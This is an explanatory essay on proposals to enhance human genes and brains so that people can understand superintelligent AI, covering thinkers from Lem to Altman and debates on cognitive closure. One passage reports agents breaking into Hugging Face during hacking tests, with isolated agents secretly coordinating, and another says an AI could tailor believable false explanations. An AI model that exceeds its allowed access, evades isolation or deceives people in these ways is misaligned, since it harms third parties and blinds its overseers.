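# Modifying human genes and brains so that people can understand and live alongside advanced AI

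## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Some writers and company founders have proposed that people alter their genes or brains so that they can understand and live alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. In 1964, the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem was already discussing devices to amplify intelligence. Mathematicians, inventors and investors have since taken up the idea for quite different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

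The proposals all start from the possibility of a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It might reach conclusions in medicine or economic policy that no human could understand. People could defer to it, as a patient takes a prescription without knowing the chemistry, but no human expert could check its advice. They could stop taking part in the decisions and accept the results. Or they could change themselves until they could understand its reasoning.

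### Three proposals

Changing people could serve three different ends, and an argument for one is often no argument at all for another.

The most familiar proposal is for people to keep pace with AI by enhancing themselves through implants, genetic changes, or both, so that they can still understand what AI systems do and have something to contribute. This works only if human ability can rise about as fast as AI ability.

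Enhancement for safety has to happen earlier, before anyone builds a superintelligence. The aim is to make some people more intelligent in the hope that they will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, set a demanding standard for a solution. He wanted to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term (Altman, 2025). His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves a user's wish to keep scrolling but works against what the user wants from life. A few enhanced researchers might be enough to solve alignment, if they are ready in time.

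In modification by the AI, a superintelligence comes first and then works out how to alter human genes and brains. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, imagined a hybrid superintelligence asking people to have children "genetically edited for higher creativity and less aggression", with silicon implants as well. The contributor thought a few people might resent the request, but that a gorgeous 3D simulation of the future child might persuade them. This approach has no pressing deadline because the AI would speed up the work. But it presupposes that someone has already solved alignment. The simulation illustrates why, since whoever chooses what it shows has a large influence on whether people agree.

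### Measures, methods and the present state of AI

Claims about how much more intelligent a person could become usually use IQ points or standard deviations (SDs), a common measure of how spread out scores are. Test makers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. About two in three people score between 85 and 115. A score of 130, two SDs above the average, is higher than roughly 98 in 100 people's scores, and only about one person in 30,000 would reach 160. Because the scale ranks people against other people, it can't measure how far a machine exceeds them, and "an IQ of 1,000" has no agreed meaning.

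Germline changes alter the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and are inherited by later generations. Somatic changes alter body cells in a living person and are not inherited. Germline changes would take longer to have an effect, because an edited embryo would need roughly twenty years or more to grow up and become a working scientist. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both.

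As of October 2026 no company has shown a machine that meets the definition of superintelligence. Altman claimed in 2025 only that existing systems were "smarter than people in many ways" and that superintelligence was close. Fortune (2026) reported that a year later he was already looking past superintelligent AI to whatever comes after it. Altman sells AI, so his word is weak evidence. Stronger evidence of what AI can do came in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation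 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators could reconstruct afterwards what the agents had done, so the episode shows a failure of monitoring rather than reasoning that no human can follow.

### Lem, Good and Vinge

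Stanislaw Lem wrote *Summa Technologiae* in the early 1960s as a secular counterpart to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, according to an essay in Nautilus. Its chapter "Intelectronics" has a section called "The Intelligence Amplifier", followed by one called "The Black Box". In a passage quoted in the essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Lem suggested that people could use an amplifier "about whose inner workings and various states we do not have the faintest idea", because they care only about what comes out. Such a device would solve its owner's problems without helping him understand the answers.

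The more drastic idea in the book is "autoevolution". According to a synopsis of a study of Lem's philosophy at the bookseller Powell's, the word means humans taking control of their own biological evolution and form to improve their condition. The study treats the *Summa* as a liberal utopia that assumes science can solve every human problem. Lem returned to the subject in *Golem XIV*, in which a superintelligent computer lectures its makers.

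The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the reason for urgency a year after Lem. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

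*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both of these passages from Good and turned the worry into a programme for changing people. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. By "singularity" he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might grow so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

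Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he thought it was probably the easier route. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in human beings, so improving a working mind ought to be easier than learning what a mind is and then building one. This argument has held up poorly because engineers did not need to understand the mind first, as Lem had guessed with his black box. By 2017, Altman could describe algorithms that worked extremely well even though they were "no longer understood by any one person."

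Most of Vinge's suggested projects were modest. He wanted human-computer teams at chess tournaments and network access for people away from their desks, and he already regarded the internet as a combined human and machine tool. By that standard, ordinary phone use also counts. He was more cautious about direct links to the brain. He wrote that a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and that tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, because an adult brain has not developed structures to receive it. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, with the connection in place while the brain forms.

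Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind that thinks better. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked, though he added that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. If he was right, a person who only thought faster would not keep up with a strongly superhuman machine. Not all of Vinge's readers accepted that the gap would be so wide. In an online debate that included Vinge, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the comparison that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which would make trying to understand the posthuman hopeless.

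Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be "clearly safer" than building AI, but by the end of the essay he was sure only that the approach deserved consideration. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself raised the serious objection that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. The essay also briefly mentions modification by the AI. Vinge imagined a universe of benevolent machine gods who grant safe wishes, and remarked that "one of _my_ wishes might be to become one of them".

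### Moravec, Kurzweil and Pearce

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had already gone further in *Mind Children* (1988), which described moving a person's mind out of the brain and into a computer. This goal was later called whole brain emulation, meaning a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. Vinge used the book's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power, and reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with it.

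Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made such estimates the centre of his case. In an article for Scientific American on the merging of mind and machine, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045. In a 2012 interview with Qualcomm, he said that by 2045 people would be unable to follow the pace of change "unless we enhance our own intelligence with artificial intelligence", and that he expected the non-biological part of a person to become "a billion times greater than the biological". However, a trend in the price of computing does not show whether a brain can absorb the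 added computing power, and a person changed that much would be keeping pace almost entirely through the non-biological part.

The British philosopher David Pearce wanted to rely more on biology. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) granted that genetic evolution is slow and AI fast, and he expected the gains from germline engineering to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He put his hopes in somatic change. People he calls biohackers would edit their own genes, use the added intelligence to make better edits, and use AI software to model each change beforehand. He predicted "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

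Pearce's own example shows how untidy gene editing could be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better. They also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same edit and then edits a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. He admits that the complications soon multiply.

Vinge feared that the violent tendencies humans inherited from evolution would make enhanced people dangerous, whereas Pearce saw those tendencies as the reason to enhance people. He wrote that the largest threat to the future of sentient life, in an age of weapons of mass destruction, comes "from conserving human nature in its present guise". The two positions are compatible if enhancement changes motives as well as intellect, but raising intelligence alone would not answer Vinge's objection.

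### Musk, Altman and the merge

In the following decade, companies began to pursue the idea. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and has described the danger in terms close to Good's. In remarks printed by Daily Maverick, he cited the defeats of human champions at chess and Go and concluded that people "soon will be far surpassed in every single way". According to *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026), he wants the implants to ensure that humans can keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. This aim is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because people whom machines surpass in every way could keep pace only if the implants let them use the machines' abilities as their own.

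Altman gave the project its usual name in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he thought, humanity might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) and fade into a side branch of evolution. He expected genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces to arrive whether or not people wanted them. The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and he believed it had already begun with phones and search engines.

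Altman does not explain how merging would put humans and AI systems on the same team. An implant in a human head does not change the AI systems that run without one, so merged humans would still share the world with machines that might compete with them for the same thing. His definition of merging is also so broad that it includes friendship with a chatbot, which gives a person no new ability to understand anything.

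### Supporters and opponents in 2025 and 2026

Altman had described merging with AI as the best hope of avoiding a conflict between species, but by June 2025 his tone had softened. *The Gentle Singularity* says that "the merge happens slowly", that many people will go on living much as before and that some will probably decide to "plug in". Merging now looks like an option for enthusiasts. Altman emphasized solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, which would matter as much to people who never merge.

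Sam Altman nevertheless invested in merging humans with AI. He co-founded Merge Labs, a company developing brain-computer interfaces, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported. The company raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI took part, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) emphasizes ease of use, saying that such interfaces will offer "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". Bloomberg described a stronger view among Silicon Valley's investors and entrepreneurs, who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

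At the TED conference in Vancouver on 14 April 2026, D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, based his case mainly on the pressure people will face to integrate with AI. "Someone you work with will get it first", he said, according to an account of the talk on the Center for Genetics and Society's website (2026). He predicted that others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". This prediction is about competition between people, and it could come true even if nobody feared AI.

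Phoenix drew on evolutionary biology for his idea of a merger with AI. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) introduces his talk with an event two billion years ago that it says saved a dying world, and his slogan in *Why humans should merge with AI* is that people need to "eat the AI". Vinge had used similar biology in 1993, citing Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism drives evolution. But mergers between cells have not been equal. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone, so the analogy doesn't show whether people would absorb AI or be absorbed by it.

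Others want people to merge with machines for broader or more personal reasons. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of man and machine. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence.

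Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, made the fullest attack on the idea in 2026. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) separates technologies that improve the human condition, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would replace it. Torres argues that uploading minds to computers would produce "digital posthumans", a new species without bodies, and expects the rich to keep uploading for themselves. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also argues that the outcome Altman considers good would itself end the human species.

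Torres's point about access is well supported, since Altman doesn't say in either essay who would get to merge. Torres describes merging itself less fairly, relying on a remark about uploading that Altman made to *The New Yorker* in 2016. A person with an implanted electrode still has a body and a family, and is not obviously a member of a new species. Torres also says that ordinary people will, "by Altman's own account", be enslaved and then eliminated. In the 2017 post, Altman predicts conflict between species and hopes to avoid it, but he describes no plan to enslave or eliminate anyone.

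Another part of the essay is harder to dismiss. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. A show of hands about other people is weak evidence, but it points to a kind of merging in which people hand over their thinking to AI and come to understand less. Enhancement is meant to do the opposite, by helping people keep pace with AI.

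Torres wants people to resist the AI companies through boycotts, protests, regulation and the deliberate poisoning of training data. The two camps disagree more sharply about whether resistance is possible than about any question concerning brains. Vinge argued that banning such technologies "merely assures that someone else will get them first", and Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) objects to such language because it presents the push past human limits as both a heroic contest and inevitable.

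## Are there things an unmodified human could never understand?

Much of the case for modifying people assumes that an ordinary human brain cannot understand some truths. A truth might be too long or intricate for anyone to work through in a lifetime, or it might require concepts that a human mind cannot form. More time, better tools or a division of labour would help with a truth that is too long, but only a change to the mind itself could help someone who cannot form the concepts.

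### Cognitive closure

In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn named the missing-concept idea "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the kind of mind, since a monkey can understand things that a rat cannot. A property closed to humans would still be real, and another creature might find it obvious.

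McGinn's main example was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but argued that people cannot discover this property through either introspection or study of the brain. Through introspection, people are aware of their experiences but learn nothing about the brain. Examining a brain reveals tissue and electrical activity, but never an experience. Scientists can reason beyond what they observe, but McGinn held that reasoning from observations of matter yields only more concepts of matter. This last step is the weakest, because physicists started from visible objects and arrived at quantum fields and curved spacetime, which resemble nothing anyone has perceived.

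The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar view through biology. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he divided open questions into problems, which people have the concepts to tackle, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first asked. He put free choice among the mysteries. He argued that the structure that gives an ability its powers also limits it, just as the genes that make an embryo grow arms keep it from growing wings. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but Chomsky often noted that no rat will master one where the right turn comes at every prime-numbered junction. The rat can see the junctions but has no concept of a prime number. Humans are animals too, and it would be strange if they alone had no such limits. Vinge's dog, which a thousand years of life would not make wise, illustrates the same argument.

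Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with other species in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even wonder about them, whereas people can ask what consciousness is and can follow and criticise proposed answers. This is a real difference, but people may understand a question without being able to answer it, and no list of unsolved problems could include questions that nobody can pose. The argument from other species therefore makes it plausible that some things are beyond human understanding, but it doesn't provide a confirmed case, because a question people can never answer looks the same as one they haven't answered yet.

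### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. On his view, people differ from a superintelligence only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both.

One of Deutsch's reasons is that some systems become universal all at once, after a small improvement. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but numerals with place value can express any number. He believes that the ability to create explanations arose in the same way, and that once people could guess at a reason, criticise it and replace it with a better one, they were not limited to a fixed set of subjects.

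Deutsch also objects to the idea of an incomprehensible realm. He argues that if something beyond all explanation affected the familiar world, people's explanations of that world would fail too, and that belief in such a realm would be no better than belief in the supernatural. This goes too far, because those explanations could still hold even if the familiar world depended on something people could never understand. Engineers explained a great deal about heat and steam before anyone knew that atoms existed, and Deutsch himself defends such higher-level explanations in the same book.

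Deutsch also relies on computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that, given enough time and storage, can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can. He modelled it on a human clerk doing calculations, and later remarked that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". So a person could perform any step of a superintelligent program by hand.

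But a person can perform the steps without understanding them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, passes each position through layers of artificial neurons. One layer has 16,384 of them (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). Writing down one number for each neuron, at one a second, would take about four and a half hours, not counting the arithmetic that produces the numbers. Someone who did all the arithmetic by hand would eventually write down an excellent move, and could do so without knowing that the game was chess.

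Turing's result therefore rules out one kind of barrier, a computation that people could not carry out even with unlimited time and paper. It doesn't show that the clerk would ever form the concepts in his head. Similarly, the processor in a locked-down phone is universal in Turing's sense, but the phone's owner can't install every program. Deutsch's argument also requires that a human brain can learn any way of thinking that another mind has. This claim is supported by the fact that people have explained stars, genes and subatomic particles, none of which their ancestors needed to understand in order to survive. But many people work hard at advanced mathematics and never follow it, which Deutsch has to attribute to interest, teaching or time. His claim remains a conjecture, as does McGinn's.

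### Checking, using, explaining and grasping

People can have several relations to a truth they did not discover, and arguments about AI often confuse them. A simple fact of arithmetic illustrates the differences. The sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is always a square. For example, 1 + 3 is 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 is 9.

Someone can check the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n² by confirming, or having a computer confirm, that each line of a proof follows from the ones before it. Someone who has only a teacher's word for the rule can still use it to calculate instantly that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000. Explaining the rule means giving the reason in terms another person can follow: each odd number is exactly the number of dots needed to add an L-shaped border to a square of dots and make the next larger square.

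People show that they have grasped an explanation by what they can do next. Someone who sees why the rule holds can work out, without help, that the even numbers 2, 4 and 6 must form a rectangle one dot longer than it is wide, and so add up to three times four. Grasping an explanation is different from being able to state it, because pupils often recite explanations they have not grasped and experts often struggle to put into words what they understand.

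Length alone can keep a person from understanding an argument, even when no single step is difficult. Suppose a proof runs to ten million lines, and a reader spends one minute on each line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. She would read 120,000 lines a year and finish after 83 years. Twenty readers sharing the work would need a little over four years, but each would have read only a twentieth of the proof. Someone who read ten times as fast could finish it alone in about eight years, but would have to remember the early parts well enough to connect them with the end. Deutsch accepts these limits of speed and memory, and Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's estimate that human thought proceeds at about ten bits per second suggests how tight they are.

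The four colour theorem is a milder case. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. A person can follow any one of these, but for decades mathematicians accepted the theorem without a proof that anyone could check entirely by hand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

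A better test of the missing-concept idea is to find something that only a machine has learned and try to teach it to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many familiar chess concepts could be recovered from AlphaZero's network after training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so its way of playing might have had nothing in common with human thinking.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They collected positions on which two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered and rejected. They searched for each concept as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the network's internal activity. The concept had to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in a rejected one at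 every step. This meant that the vector v had to satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ is its activity along the rejected one. Of the vectors that met this condition, the method took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to keep the concept simple.

The team then filtered the candidates, first by whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program on positions involving the concept, trained the early version on some examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's chess is beyond human understanding, because many candidate vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. A second filter kept concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's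 games than from human games.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
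|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle gives an example of what they were learning. The grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. The exchange looks like a blunder, but White stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king. White would be losing if the pawn had stayed at home. The idea broke with the principles the grandmaster had grown up with,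 yet it can be explained in a few sentences.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show more than that. They acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that studying AlphaZero's play may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule out these explanations. Even after the teaching, the players missed more than half of the moves.

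It is also unclear how much the players understood. They could often give reasons for a particular move, but the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. The experiment is still evidence against the strongest form of the closure argument, which holds that a machine that learned without people would think in ways people could not understand. The best human players learned at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge from examples, without any modification to their brains. The experiment doesn't show whether they could learn the network's other concepts, because the selection process favoured teachable ones.

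### Proofs that nobody has digested

Mathematics provided a much larger test in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as massive and controversial. The proof was 166 pages long. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans".

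On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had found that the model had solved one of his favourite problems and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

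Other readers had similar trouble. Researchers interviewed by The Verge found explanations and formulas that made no sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* recounted that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. Proofs are valuable partly because they give mathematicians ideas that they can use elsewhere, but a proof that nobody can follow gives them only the answer.

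Two later cases show how far people's ability to check a result can exceed their understanding of it. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had put Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. If the proof holds, it settles the first part of another prize problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version is about a million lines, which would take the one-line-a-minute reader more than eight years. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean version corresponded to the actual problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

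On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) observed that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true had meant explaining why, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it.

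None of this is good evidence of cognitive closure. Much of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which editors can fix. OpenAI's staff edited one of the papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable. The mathematicians have also had only ten or twelve weeks. Reviewers can spend years on a long technical paper by a human, so it would be normal for them to still be confused even by a proof made entirely of familiar ideas.

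The Yang-Mills proof seems to consist largely of ideas within human reach. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On his account, people lacked labour rather than the ability to understand the concepts. Stronger evidence that some ideas are beyond human understanding would be a proof that the best mathematicians still could not explain after decades of study with good teachers and clear exposition. The technology is too new for such a proof to exist yet.

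Checking a proof also takes some understanding. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. On the day of OpenAI's large release, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI also withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of an elementary error. All three came from a group that had no Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

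Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. People wrote the questions, the statements are short, and software such as Lean can check the answers. Nobody has an equivalent for checking a superintelligence's advice on medicine or economic policy, so people who can't follow the reasoning might have to rely on a second AI to vet it.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes the question is settled. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that advanced AI will make some decisions that nobody, including the AI, can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that some of its accurate explanations will be impossible for any human to completely understand.

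He illustrates the first claim with a program that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but useless, while giving only the two most important would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the outcome. A large neural network has billions of such weights.

He adds a mathematical argument from compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model that produced the decision, without losing anything that matters to the decision, and no method can shorten every possible message without loss. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot be given a shorter string of its own. He concludes that some decisions must have no shorter explanation.

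Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility on differences in intelligence. He points out that universities select students by test scores because harder subjects demand more ability, and that adults simplify explanations for small children. He expects a similar or larger gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult, and predicts that people could not understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states and so cannot fully understand a mind with many more. He later suggested, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence someone would need to design or understand it.

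The answer depends largely on how strictly we define "understand". A mechanic understands why a tyre hardens as she pumps it up, though she tracks none of the molecules inside. If understanding required complete accuracy, neither she nor anyone else would understand anything about tyres. A more useful test of an explanation is whether it identifies what would have changed the result. If a bank truthfully tells a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan with a slightly higher income, he has learned something important, even if 99 other facts played a part in the decision.

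The compression argument has a different weakness. It proves that some strings, those without any pattern, have no shorter description. An AI system that makes good decisions must use patterns, although they may be long and complicated. If a decision has no shorter explanation, the AI doesn't have one either, and Yampolskiy agrees that another AI would face the same problem. The same reply applies to his use of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A superintelligence working within the system could not prove them either. These limits apply to every mind, so they give no reason to modify people.

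The IQ figure is uninformative because IQ scores only rank people against one another. The minimum intelligence needed to understand an algorithm would also be hard to measure, because it depends on how well the algorithm is taught. Schools now teach teenagers calculus, which was once difficult for the best thinkers in Europe.

Yampolskiy's argument holds up only as a practical claim. He concedes that people could in theory compute whatever a superintelligence computes, given infinite time, but says that they will "fail in practice". Deutsch could accept almost all of that, and the million lines of Lean code support it. Yampolskiy also argues persuasively that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations will not notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. A capable system could also tailor a false explanation to what a particular listener can follow, and he expects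 such lies to be highly believable. A listener who can repeat an explanation but can't check or extend it has no protection against this.

The kind of limit people face also determines what a modified brain would need. If an explanation is too long for people to follow, extra speed and memory would help, but so would clearer writing, larger teams and external software, all of which are cheaper than surgery and easier to undo. If humans cannot grasp some concept at all, someone would have to change how the brain forms concepts, and would need to know which concept was missing. Nobody with an unmodified brain could identify it, so the instructions would have to come from a mind that already had the concept, most likely the AI.

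## Can people take part in a machine civilisation without being modified?

People already take part in societies whose science and law they do not understand. Someone who cannot explain how a vaccine works can still own a house, serve on a jury and vote. Being unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning would therefore not automatically exclude anyone from a society run largely by machines. Whether people would need modified brains depends on what taking part involves.

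### Four ways of taking part

Holding rights and property requires less mental ability than other ways of taking part. A newborn baby can inherit a house, and a man with advanced dementia keeps his right not to be assaulted, though neither can explain what a right is. Guardians act for them and courts enforce their claims. Greater intelligence might help an owner defend a claim, but the claim still depends on whether those in power are willing to respect it.

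Having a say in decisions demands more. Voters have to notice when prices rise and be able to remove the people responsible, though they don't need to know how to run a central bank. Unmodified people can do this when the results show up in daily life and someone can explain the options in ordinary words. It is much harder when the harm takes decades to appear, or when only a machine can trace the cause. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher asked whether government by algorithm undermines the legitimacy of public decisions. He considered human review of algorithms and enhancing people's minds as ways to keep people involved, but he doubted that such measures would work without endangering other things people value in public decision-making.

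Work can matter to the person who does it or to other people. A carpenter may love making chairs that a factory could make better, and superintelligence need not stop her. Her work matters to other people only if they would be worse off without it, which depends on both her skill and what machines can do.

People could also go on singing, cooking and writing for one another with the brains they have. They would need modified minds only if they wanted to follow a culture that machines had made for themselves. But a culture can thrive and still have little influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states.

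### The speed gap

Suppose a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. If the person pauses for one minute before answering, the machine has time for nearly 17 hours of thought. It has almost 42 days during an hour's meeting, about eleven months while the person sleeps for eight hours, and 4,000 years between elections held four years apart. The factor of 1,000 is illustrative, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects that superintelligent systems could run "hundreds of times faster" than people.

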